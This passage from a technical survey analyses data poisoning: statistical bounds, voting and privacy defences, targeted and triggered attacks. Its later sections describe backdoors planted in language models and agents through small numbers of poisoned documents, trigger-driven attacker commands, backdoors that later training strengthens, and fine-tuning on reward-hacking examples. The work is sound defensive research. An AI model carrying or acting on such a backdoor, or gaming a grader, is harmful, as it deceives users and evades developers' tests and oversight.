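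This is the same expression as in the error-count guarantee, but here it applies to a learner that minimises a surrogate loss. The result requires that loss to have a bounded slope. The hinge loss has a slope as large as the features, so a provider would have to limit the size of the features first.

### A bound that holds for every learner

Any learner turns a training sample into a classifier. For a sample S of n examples, let f(S) be the clean accuracy of that classifier, averaged over any randomness in the learner. Then f is a test function with values between 0 and 1 that takes a whole sample as input instead of a single example. Let Pⁿ and Qⁿ be the distributions of n independent draws from P and from Q. By the inequality for bounded test functions, the learner's expected clean accuracy changes by at most the total variation distance between Pⁿ and Qⁿ when the training sample is drawn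 from Qⁿ instead of Pⁿ.

To limit that distance, draw n independent pairs from the optimal coupling of P and Q. Each pair agrees with probability 1 − δ, so the two samples are identical with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. Therefore

TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) uses an inequality for two independent experiments that gives the same formula. If the experiments have total variation distances a and b, the distance for the pair is at most a + b − ab, which equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Applying this inequality repeatedly, adding one example at a time, gives the formula for n examples.

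With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.095, so no learner's expected accuracy can change by more than about 9.5 percentage points. If δ rises to 0.01, the bound is above 0.9999 and therefore useless. For small δ, the bound is close to 1 − e^(−nδ), which depends only on nδ, the expected number of examples that differ.

| Expected number of differing examples (nδ) | Largest change in expected accuracy |
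|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 9.5 points |
| 0.69 | 50 points |
| 1 | 63 points |
| 10 | 99.995 points |

For empirical risk minimisation, more data at a fixed poisoned fraction improves the guarantee, because the sampling error shrinks. Here more data makes it worse. In the running example a million messages contain 10,000 poisoned ones, and the bound would fall below 10 points only if δ were about one in ten million. (In experiments with language models, which the next section covers, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share.)

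No bound smaller than 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ holds for every learner. Suppose the poison contains a word that never occurs in clean mail. A learner could return a filter that is always wrong if that word appears in the training set, and a perfect filter otherwise. Its expected accuracy would fall by exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The bound applies only to accuracy averaged over training sets, so a bound of 9.5 points is compatible with a 90.5 percent chance that accuracy is unchanged and a 9.5 percent chance that the filter is always wrong.

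Other kinds of shift are harder to notice in a sample. Renner, in *On the Variational Distance of Independently Repeated Experiments*, proves that if P and Q differ only on outcomes with probability at least p, the distance between whole samples is at most √(n/(2p)) · δ. If an adversary relabels mail at random so that the share of spam rises from 49.5 to 50.5 percent, δ is 0.01, but the distance between whole samples of 1,000 labels is at most 0.32. If the adversary instead introduces a new kind of message that makes up 1 percent of the data, the distance is almost 1.

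Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, found a formula that covers both cases up to a constant factor. For an example z drawn from an equal mixture of P and Q, let

U = (p(z) − q(z))/(p(z) + q(z)).

The distance between whole samples is of the same order as the average of √(U₁² + … + Uₙ²), or 1 if that is smaller. At one extreme, P and Q differ only on examples that just one of them can produce. Such an example has U = ±1, so a single one is enough to tell the samples apart, and the distance is of order nδ. At the other extreme, P and Q differ slightly on common examples. Each U is then small, so it takes many examples to make the sum under the root large, and the distance is of order √n · δ.

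An adversary can choose poison of the rare kind, so a provider can't rely on the slower growth. The slower growth wouldn't help in the running example anyway, because the proof by Avital and colleagues implies that the distance between whole samples is at least 1 − exp(−nδ²/2) for any poison. With a million messages and δ = 0.01, this lower bound is 1 − e^(−50), which is almost 1. A useful guarantee for that much poison has to use some property of the learner.

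### Voting over small random subsets

A learner can be built from many classifiers so that few of them are trained on poisoned examples. From here on, N is the size of the full training set, not the poison distribution. In bagging, the provider draws n of the N examples at random, with replacement, and trains a classifier on them. It repeats this many times with fresh draws, and the classifiers vote on each message. Jia, Cao and Gong analysed the method's resistance to poisoning in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Random subsampling was also used earlier to defend against adaptive adversaries, but with a single subsample and no vote.

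Suppose an adversary replaces K of the N examples. A random subset avoids all of them with probability (1 − K/N)ⁿ, and a classifier trained on such a subset is the same as it would have been without the attack. Let v be the share of classifiers that label a given message correctly when the data are clean. The attack can reduce this share by at most 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ, so with two labels the majority stays correct as long as

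v − [1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ] > ½.

If the clean classifiers agree unanimously, v is 1 and the condition becomes (1 − K/N)ⁿ > ½. Solving for K gives

K < N(1 − 2^(−1/n)) ≈ 0.69 N/n,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For N = 50,000 and n = 500, the vote tolerates 69 poisoned examples.

This is the whole-sample bound with the small n in place of N. By this bound, poison reaches just under half of the classifiers. That guarantee would be useless for a single filter, but a majority vote needs only a little more than half of its members to be right.

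The figure of 0.69N/n assumes that there are two labels, that nearly every classifier trained on n clean examples classifies the message correctly, and that the vote covers so many subsets that chance does not affect the result. It also assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example in a subset is enough to change the vote of the classifier trained on that subset. If only 90 percent of the clean classifiers are right about a message, the tolerance falls from 69 to 51, and at 75 percent it falls to 28.

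The guarantee for single messages also bounds overall error. Suppose a filter trained on 500 clean messages has an expected error of 2 percent, and the adversary replaces 28 of the 50,000 messages. The poison then affects at most 24.4 percent of the classifiers, so the vote can misclassify a message only if at least 25.6 percent of the clean classifiers do. By Markov's inequality, such messages make up at most 2/0.256, or about 8 percent, of clean mail.

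The drawback is that each classifier learns from little data. To withstand the 10,000 poisoned messages in the running example, the provider would have to train each classifier on at most 68 of its million messages.

### Voting over partitions

The provider can also split the data into separate parts, train one classifier on each and combine their predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi introduced this method as deep partition aggregation, and *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) restates its guarantee. A fixed hash function assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example affects only one classifier. Each changed vote reduces the winning label's lead by at most two. Therefore, K additions or removals cannot change a prediction if the winning label leads by at least 2K + 1 votes.

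Splitting 50,000 examples into parts of about 500 gives 100 classifiers, and a unanimous vote tolerates 49 added examples. Random subsets tolerate 69 because several poisoned examples often land in the same subset, where the extra ones do no further harm. With partitions, an adversary who knows the hash function can send each poisoned example to a different part. Replacing an example can affect two parts, the one it leaves and the one that receives the new example, so the vote tolerates only 24 replacements. However, the partition guarantee is deterministic, and the provider uses each example only once.

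Neither method accounts for the adversary having to use the same poison against every message. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes how many predictions an adversary can change at once with a given amount of poison. It also replaces the random draws in bagging with hashing, which limits how many classifiers any one example can influence.

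Splitting the training data into smaller parts gives more votes but weaker classifiers, so partition voting improves with base learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on automatically varied copies of their training images. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples that partition voting could tolerate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and more than tripled it on a set of traffic signs. Where labels are scarce, there may not be enough data to split. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on classifying the nodes of a network, in which poisoning of both labels and links typically limited the number of parts to around ten. Hardly any usable guarantee remained, even against one poisoned label or link.

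It may be better to drop the worst-case assumption that one poisoned example changes a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels an adversary must flip in each part of the training data to change that part's vote, and then find the fewest flips that would change the outcome. Suppose ten classifiers agree and changing each one's vote takes 30 flips. The adversary must change at least five votes, which takes 150 flips, while the usual guarantee would count only five.

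On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation withstood up to 26.5 percent more label flips for the median test image than 1,000 parts without it. The main results apply only to label flips and to an idealised neural network of infinite width.

Voting also works for text generation. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have several language models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). With this method, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that no adversary who modifies up to 0.5 percent of the training data can make an AI agent issue certain harmful commands to its software tools. The method is slow to run because every model has to process each request.

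### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomised learners, originally meant to protect the people whose data they use. A learner has it with parameter ρ (written ε in the literature) if replacing any one training example multiplies the probability of every set of outputs by at most e^ρ. Replacing K examples therefore multiplies the probability by at most e^(Kρ).

This limits the damage from poison. For any t, an adversary who replaces K examples can raise the probability that the learner returns a classifier with clean error above t by a factor of at most e^(Kρ). The expected clean error is the integral of this probability over t from 0 to 1, so it also rises by at most that factor. If the expected error is 2 percent without poison and ρ = 0.01, then 69 poisoned examples can raise it to at most 4 percent, and 300 can raise it to at most about 40 percent. As Kamath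 notes, the guarantee stays meaningful as long as the number of changed examples is at most on the order of 1/ρ.

Kamath contrasts differential privacy with robust methods for estimating averages. The robust methods need the clean data to be well-behaved but tolerate a constant fraction of poisoned data, whereas privacy must hold for every dataset and mainly addresses a change to a single example.

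A standard way to release a count privately is to add random noise of size about 1/ρ. To tolerate the 10,000 poisoned messages in the running example, ρ would need to be about 1/10,000, so every count would carry noise of about 10,000, as much as the poison could add. With a million messages, this is an error of 1 percent in a count of common messages, but it would completely hide the counts of rare words.

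### The lethal dose conjecture

For a given message, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the right label with at least a fixed probability. For a training set of size N, the tolerances of subset and partition voting are both a constant times N/n. The lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues states that, for every learner, an adversary who inserts or removes on average a constant times N/n examples can make the prediction no better than a random guess. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

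The idea behind the conjecture is to compare two possible clean distributions at distance δ that require different labels for the message. By the whole-sample bound, switching between them changes the probability of any answer learned from n clean examples by at most nδ, so a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. As with the adaptive adversary earlier, changing δN examples on average is enough to turn a sample from one into a sample from the other. If about 1/δ clean examples are also enough for the learner, then the number it needs, n, is about 1/δ, and δN is about N/n, as the conjecture says.

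Wang and colleagues give proofs for three artificial tasks. In the simplest, instance memorisation, m equally common inputs have unrelated labels. A learner has to see an input to learn its label, which takes on the order of m examples, and an adversary has to change only that input's copies, which make up 1/m of the data. In the second task, no two inputs share a label. The third has normally distributed classes with equal spread, and for it the paper proves only a lower limit on the number of clean examples needed, so the two halves of the argument match only when that limit can be reached.

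In instance memorisation, the figure of 0.69N/n can be compared with the number of poisoned examples that defeats every learner. Suppose there are 200 equally common messages, two labels and N = 50,000 training examples. Each message then appears about 250 times, and if an adversary relabels 125 copies of one message, no learner can do better than guess its label. Suppose also that classifiers trained on random subsets of n = 500 examples vote on each label, and each classifier guesses at random for any message it hasn't seen. On clean data, about 96 percent of them label a given message correctly, so the vote is guaranteed to tolerate 61 poisoned examples, about half of the 125 that defeat every learner. A learner that gives each message its most common label in the full training set would tolerate 124, but only because it suits this task.

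The conjecture can't hold with the same constant for every task. Suppose all 50,000 examples are copies of one offer, which 51 percent of users mark as spam. A learner must take the majority vote of about 4,100 clean labels to be right 90 percent of the time, so N/n is about 12. An adversary must relabel about 500 examples to overturn the majority in the full sample. The ratio of 500 to 12 grows without limit as the labels become more evenly split and the dataset grows. In this task the distributions differ only on common outcomes, so their whole-sample distance grows like √n · δ, and a learner needs on the order of 1/δ² clean examples instead of 1/δ. Partition voting works poorly here, because a vote among 12 parts withstands only about five changed votes.

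The conjecture is about the prediction for one message, and Suya and colleagues consider it too pessimistic for attacks that only add examples and aim to reduce overall accuracy. With 200 unrelated messages, relabelling 125 copies of one message makes the learner guess on that message, which is 0.5 percent of clean mail. To make it guess on all 200, the adversary would have to relabel half of the training set.

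## Small groups, chosen inputs and triggers

The limits on clean error apply to the average over all mail, so an adversary who cares about only a small part of it, such as a rival's bids, can concentrate the errors there.

### How far accuracy can move within a group

Let G be a group of labelled messages, such as all mail to one customer, and let P(A | G) be the share of the group's clean mail that falls in event A. For every event A,

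|P(A | G) − Q(A | G)| ≤ δ/P(G).

To prove this, suppose first that poisoning does not enlarge the group, so that Q(G) ≤ P(G). Dividing by P(G) instead of Q(G) then gives the same or a smaller number, so Q(A | G) is at least Q(A and G)/P(G). Therefore

P(A | G) − Q(A | G) ≤ [P(A and G) − Q(A and G)]/P(G) ≤ δ/P(G).

The same inequality holds for the part of the group outside A, whose share rises by exactly as much as A's share falls, so the bound limits both increases and decreases in A's share. If poisoning enlarges the group, exchanging P and Q in the argument gives the bound δ/Q(G), which is smaller than δ/P(G).

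With δ = 1 percent, a fixed filter's measured accuracy can move by up to 10 points in a group that makes up a tenth of the mail, and by up to 50 points in a group that makes up a fiftieth. An adversary reaches these limits by replacing messages only within the group. If the adversary can only add mail and aims all of it at the group, poison can make up 9.2 percent of the larger group's data or 33.6 percent of the smaller group's.

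For a trained filter ĥ, the realisable case is simple. Empirical risk minimisation with unlimited data has a clean error of at most 2δ. The errors inside G are some of these errors, so they make up at most 2δ of all mail, and the error within the group is at most

2δ/P(G).

If the adversary can only add mail, ε/(1 − ε) takes the place of 2δ. The table shows the limits for 1 percent poison.

| Group's share of clean mail | Change in a fixed filter's error | Error of a trained filter, replacement | Error of a trained filter, addition only |
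|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10 points | 20% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 20 points | 40% | 20.2% |
| 2% | 50 points | No guarantee | 50.5% |
| 1% | No limit | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The bounds in the replacement column cannot be improved for empirical risk minimisation, because the earlier attack made the filter that counts suspicious words misclassify every message in a group that made up 2 percent of the mail.

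In the agnostic case, poisoning can make the classifier wrong on every member of even a large group. In the example with newsletters and receipts, receipts made up 31 percent of the mail, and 1 percent of added newsletters raised the error on receipts from 0 to 100 percent.

Training a separate filter for each group prevents this. The distance between clean and corrupted mail within a group is at most δ/P(G), so the usual guarantee limits the group's excess error to 2δ/P(G), plus the sampling error. A filter trained only on receipts would have let receipts through, because the poison contained none. However, each filter learns from less data, and the provider has to choose the groups in advance.

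### An adversary who knows the message

Now suppose the adversary wants the filter to misclassify one particular message. The clean distribution produces a training sample and, independently, a target message. The adversary sees both and replaces up to a fraction ε of the training examples. The learner trains on the altered sample before receiving the target, then classifies it. The error is the probability, over random samples and targets, that the learner misclassifies the target.

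The 2ε limit covers the errors of one filter trained on one corrupted dataset. It does not apply here because this adversary can prepare different poison for every target. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that in the realisable case the smallest error a learner can guarantee is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension.

The factor d appears because the adversary can use the whole budget on whichever of d regions contains the target. Suppose ten different offers each make up just under 2 percent of the mail, and the rest is a legitimate newsletter. The classifiers in the class label the offers in every possible way but always pass the newsletter, so d is 10. With ε = 1 percent, the adversary can relabel half of the copies of any one offer, leaving the learner to guess its label. A random target is one of the ten offers almost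 20 percent of the time, and half of the guesses are wrong, so the error is about 10 percent, or dε. An adversary who had to choose one attack for all targets could spoil only one offer, which would lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

Partition voting, described earlier, achieves an error of the same order. If the learner splits the n training messages, in order, into 4εn parts of 1/(4ε) messages each, replacing εn messages affects at most a quarter of the classifiers. The vote can then be wrong about a message only if at least a quarter of the classifiers would be wrong about it without poison. In the realisable case, the best learners have an expected error of order d divided by the number of training examples, which is 4dε here. By Markov's inequality, the expected share of messages that at least a quarter of the classifiers get wrong is at most four times this expected error,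 still of order dε.

A voting learner of this kind is deterministic. Hanneke and colleagues note that their learner can also report, with each prediction, a number of training examples that can be replaced without changing it. This guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. The classifier produced by voting may also lie outside the original class. For linear filters with D features, Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner that outputs a single linear filter, but its error limit grows like D³ε.

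In the running example, d = 100 and ε = 1 percent, so dε = 1. There is therefore no guarantee for a chosen message, even though the poison term in the limit on overall error is only 2 percent. Reducing dε to 1 percent would mean the adversary could control at most 100 of the million training messages.

### Why the agnostic case needs randomness

Suppose half of all users mark an offer as spam and half mark it as legitimate. The lowest possible error in predicting the next user's label is 50 percent, but poisoning can make a deterministic learner do much worse. For example, if the learner predicts the majority label among a million users, the number of spam labels is nearly always within 1,500 of half a million. An adversary who knows the next label can therefore nearly always reverse the majority, whenever it matches that label, by changing about 1,500 labels. This is 0.15 percent of the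 data, and it raises the error above 99 percent.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness. As the share of spam labels rises from 0 to 1, a reasonable learner's probability of answering "spam" rises from near 0 to near 1, so at some share it equals one half. At that share, changing at most a constant multiple of √n examples can reverse the answer for almost every sample.

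In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) showed that randomised learners can do better. The smallest excess error these learners can guarantee is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors.

For a single offer, the learner can draw about 1/ε labels at random and follow their majority. The adversary doesn't know which labels the learner will draw, as with the subsampling used earlier against adaptive adversaries. With ε = 1 percent, the learner might draw 101 labels, of which about one is poisoned. Changing one label reverses a correct majority only if the vote was 51 to 50, which happens about 8 percent of the time when users are evenly split. In general, the poison changes the answer with probability of order √ε, and the small sample adds an error of the same order.

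No learner can do better than order √ε on this problem. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner outputs "spam" when a share p of the labels are spam, and again let ε be 1 percent.

1. If the learner's excess error on clean data is more than 10 points, which is √ε, the claim already holds. Otherwise F(0.3) is at most ¼ and F(0.7) is at least ¾, because a wrong answer at either point costs 40 points.
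2. Divide the range from 0.3 to 0.7 into 20 steps of 0.02. F rises by at least 0.5 in total, so over at least one step it rises by at least 0.025.
3. Let the true share of spam labels be the midpoint of that step. If the next label is spam, the adversary moves the share in the training data to the lower end. If the next label is legitimate, the adversary moves it to the upper end. Either move changes about 1 percent of the labels and makes the wrong answer more likely.

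For other values of ε, the range has width 4√ε and the steps have width 2ε, so F rises by at least √ε/4 over some step. This forces an excess error of order √ε.

With d equally common offers, the adversary changes only the labels of the target offer. That offer makes up 1/d of the data, so the poisoned share of its labels is dε, and the excess error becomes √(dε). A learner might infer something about the target from the labels on other offers, so in their proof Chornomaz and colleagues draw each offer's share of spam labels independently at random.

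For a finite class of m filters, their learner picks a filter h with probability proportional to

e^(−t·train(h)), where t = √(ln m/ε)

and train(h) is the training error. Replacing a fraction ε of the data changes each training error by at most ε, so it changes each filter's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tε), where 2tε = 2√(ε ln m). Picking at random instead of minimising raises the expected training error by at most (ln m)/t = √(ε ln m). A larger t would make the learner more accurate on its training data but easier to manipulate. For an infinite class, the learner first uses a small random subsample to choose a finite set of representative filters, which in effect replaces ln m with d, up to logarithmic factors.

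The adversary gains nothing from seeing the learner's random numbers if the learner uses them as follows. The learner computes the probability b of answering "spam", draws one number r uniformly between 0 and 1, and answers "spam" if r is at most b. Poison that changes b to b′ changes the answer only if r lies between b and b′, which happens with probability |b − b′| whether or not the adversary sees r.

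The proved constants are too large for practical use. The upper limit is 36√(dε) · ln(e/(dε)), which drops below 100 percent only when dε is less than about four in a million. With d = 100, that is fewer than one poisoned message in 20 million. Collecting more data at the same ε does not remove the excess error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that every learner has a fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of order √(dε) at infinitely many sample sizes.

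### Triggers

An adversary who can also influence the message to be classified can add a trigger, a pattern that ordinary mail does not contain. Poisoned training data can teach the filter to respond to the trigger as the adversary chooses, which is called a backdoor. For example, a spammer might train the filter to pass any message containing a certain made-up word.

Let T be the set of messages with the trigger. Its clean probability P(T) is zero or close to it, so the group limit δ/P(T) gives no useful bound. If two filters agree on all mail outside T, their clean errors are almost identical, even if one blocks every triggered message and the other lets them all through. A limit on clean error therefore cannot restrict what a filter does with triggered mail, and tests on clean mail cannot distinguish the two filters.

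A backdoor is possible only if the class contains a filter with the chosen behaviour. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* expresses this condition through "memorization capacity", the number of labels a class can memorise on inputs that do not matter for clean data. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor attack of the kind the paper studies can succeed. If it is at least k, the adversary can install k different backdoors at once. A linear filter with a weight for a word that never appears in clean mail has spare capacity, because changing that weight does not affect clean mail.

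When poison makes up a fair share of the data, a learner that does well on the corrupted data must also learn the backdoor. By the mixture identity, err_Q(h) is at least ε err_N(h). Therefore

err_N(h) ≤ err_Q(h)/ε,

where err_N(h) is the share of poison on which h does not give the adversary's label. If a filter has an error of 0.1 percent on data that is 1 percent poison, it gets at most 10 percent of the poison "wrong", so it follows the poison at least 90 percent of the time. The same identity limits its clean error to 0.101 percent, so the filter works well on ordinary mail too.

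The argument fails when ε is very small. If only 0.01 percent of the data is poison, a filter with an error of 0.1 percent could ignore every trigger. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) prove a similar bound for predicted probabilities, with the same factor 1/ε and an extra term for overlap between triggered and clean inputs. They leave open when an attack can succeed as the poisoned fraction shrinks towards zero.

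A low err_N also does not show how the filter treats triggered messages that differ from the poison. This matters when the adversary adds triggers to training examples but leaves their labels correct. If only legitimate messages carry the trigger in training, a filter can fit them perfectly and still block triggered spam. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions on the trigger under which the backdoor does carry over to such messages. The paper's bound on the backdoor's failure rate contains the factor 1/α, where α is the poisoned share of the examples with the target label.

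### Backdoors in language models

Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from public web pages. An adversary can publish pages but controls only a tiny share of the total. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) showed that poisoning 0.1 percent of the data in this first stage, called pretraining, could install several unwanted behaviours. Most of them survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and the simplest attacks still worked at 0.001 percent.

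In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and other institutions tested whether the share of poison matters at all. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave larger models proportionally more text but fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

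The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Without the trigger, the models wrote normal text.

In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

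The bound err_Q/ε cannot explain these results, because it would require an error rate on the corrupted text below about two in a million. The results are consistent with the whole-sample bound, but that bound allows almost any change once the data contain a few poisoned examples. A more likely explanation is that the trigger never appears in clean text. Every document with the trigger is then poisoned, however much clean text the data contain, so no clean examples counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

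Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, all with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned responses 7 percent of the time, about as often as before training. When they added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only 20 percent of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16 percent under the special instruction and did not change under the ordinary one.

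Their explanation is that the special instruction and the programming task always appear together in the poisoned data, so nothing in that data links the behaviour to the instruction in particular. The clean examples contain the task without the instruction, so the model learns to treat the instruction as the trigger. Clarke and colleagues found this effect in small models and on datasets they built for the purpose.

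### Backdoors in agents

Souly and colleagues (2025) used simple backdoors that triggered behaviours Anthropic describes as low-stakes. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

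The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one run contained the command. The table shows success rates after all training for two kinds of trigger.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text in the user's request | Rare string in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

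The chance that a single run goes wrong could be much lower than 92.7 percent. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of about 8 percent per run would produce this figure over 32 runs, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. If some prompts nearly always trigger the command and others never do, the average rate per run could be as high as 92.7 percent.

The poisoned models never issued the command in response to ordinary requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06 percent of runs on versions of the test prompts without the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

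The results seem at first to conflict with the 2025 finding that a few hundred documents are enough. In one series of runs with the largest model and the rare string, reducing the poison from 0.1 to 0.0005 percent lowered the success rate from 20 to 1.4 percent, even though the smaller share was still 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study.

However, Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish directly after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues required an exact command after several stages of clean training, which is probably harder to install. Hu and colleagues also kept the amount of text fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and the experiment cannot show which one matters. Neither study found that larger models are harder to poison.

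### What later training does to a backdoor

Clean training after the attack can weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. In the agent study, the ordinary-text trigger's success rate in the largest model stayed between 91 and 93 percent through all three later training stages. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, their language-switching backdoor slowly faded.

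*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, installed during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. After clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others, the trigger no longer made the responses more harmful.

Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that clean reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can strengthen a backdoor. After poisoned fine-tuning, the attack worked at most 0.2 percent of the time. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on separate test inputs. The attacker had chosen a behaviour that also helped the model earn rewards, so ordinary training reinforced it. The finished model may therefore be unsafe even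 if a test after an earlier stage of training found almost no sign of a backdoor.

Because filters can miss small amounts of poison, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent is about to do. A developer can restrict the agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment, or require a person to approve risky commands. These measures can work even if nobody knows the trigger.

### Theories of why so little poison is enough

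Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help explain why a little poison can install a backdoor while barely affecting performance on clean data. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study how strong a trigger must be when the poisoned fraction is small. In their model, the clean data form two normally distributed classes, and a trigger of strength s shifts an input by a distance proportional to s.

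A linear classifier responds only to the trigger's effect on the average input. Poisoned training shifts its weights in proportion to εs, and the trigger shifts an input in proportion to s, so the effect on the score is proportional to εs². A model that can learn new features can build a detector that squares the trigger signal, so the effect grows like εs⁴. To keep the attack equally successful with a hundredth of the poison, the adversary needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model that learns features. In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to ε². Feature learning gave the adversary the same advantage in neural networks trained on images.

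This explains part of the 2025 result. The share of poisoned examples fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest language model to the largest. According to the theory, the largest model should need a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, but the same kind of trigger worked on both. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it accounts for the share of poisoned examples but not their number, and it cannot explain why a nearly constant number is enough.

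*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how poison affects performance on clean data. At the best parameters for clean data, the slope of the clean loss is zero. If the loss is smooth, poisoning a small fraction ε of the data moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, so the clean loss rises only in proportion to ε². With a tenth of the poison, the rise is a hundredth as large. The constant of proportionality depends on how steep the loss is on the poisoned examples, so extreme examples can still do a lot of harm.

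In the language models that Halder and colleagues trained, the harm grew as a fractional power of ε instead of following the ε² rule, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. They can reproduce such powers in a simplified model where rare, extreme examples carry useful information. In that model, as with the clipped averages earlier, the best cut-off for extreme values depends on ε. For one choice of how common the extremes are, the harm grows like √ε when the number of parameters is a fixed multiple of the number of examples, and like ε when data are plentiful. The language model experiments used more poison than typical backdoor studies and measured only performance on clean text, not the response to a trigger.
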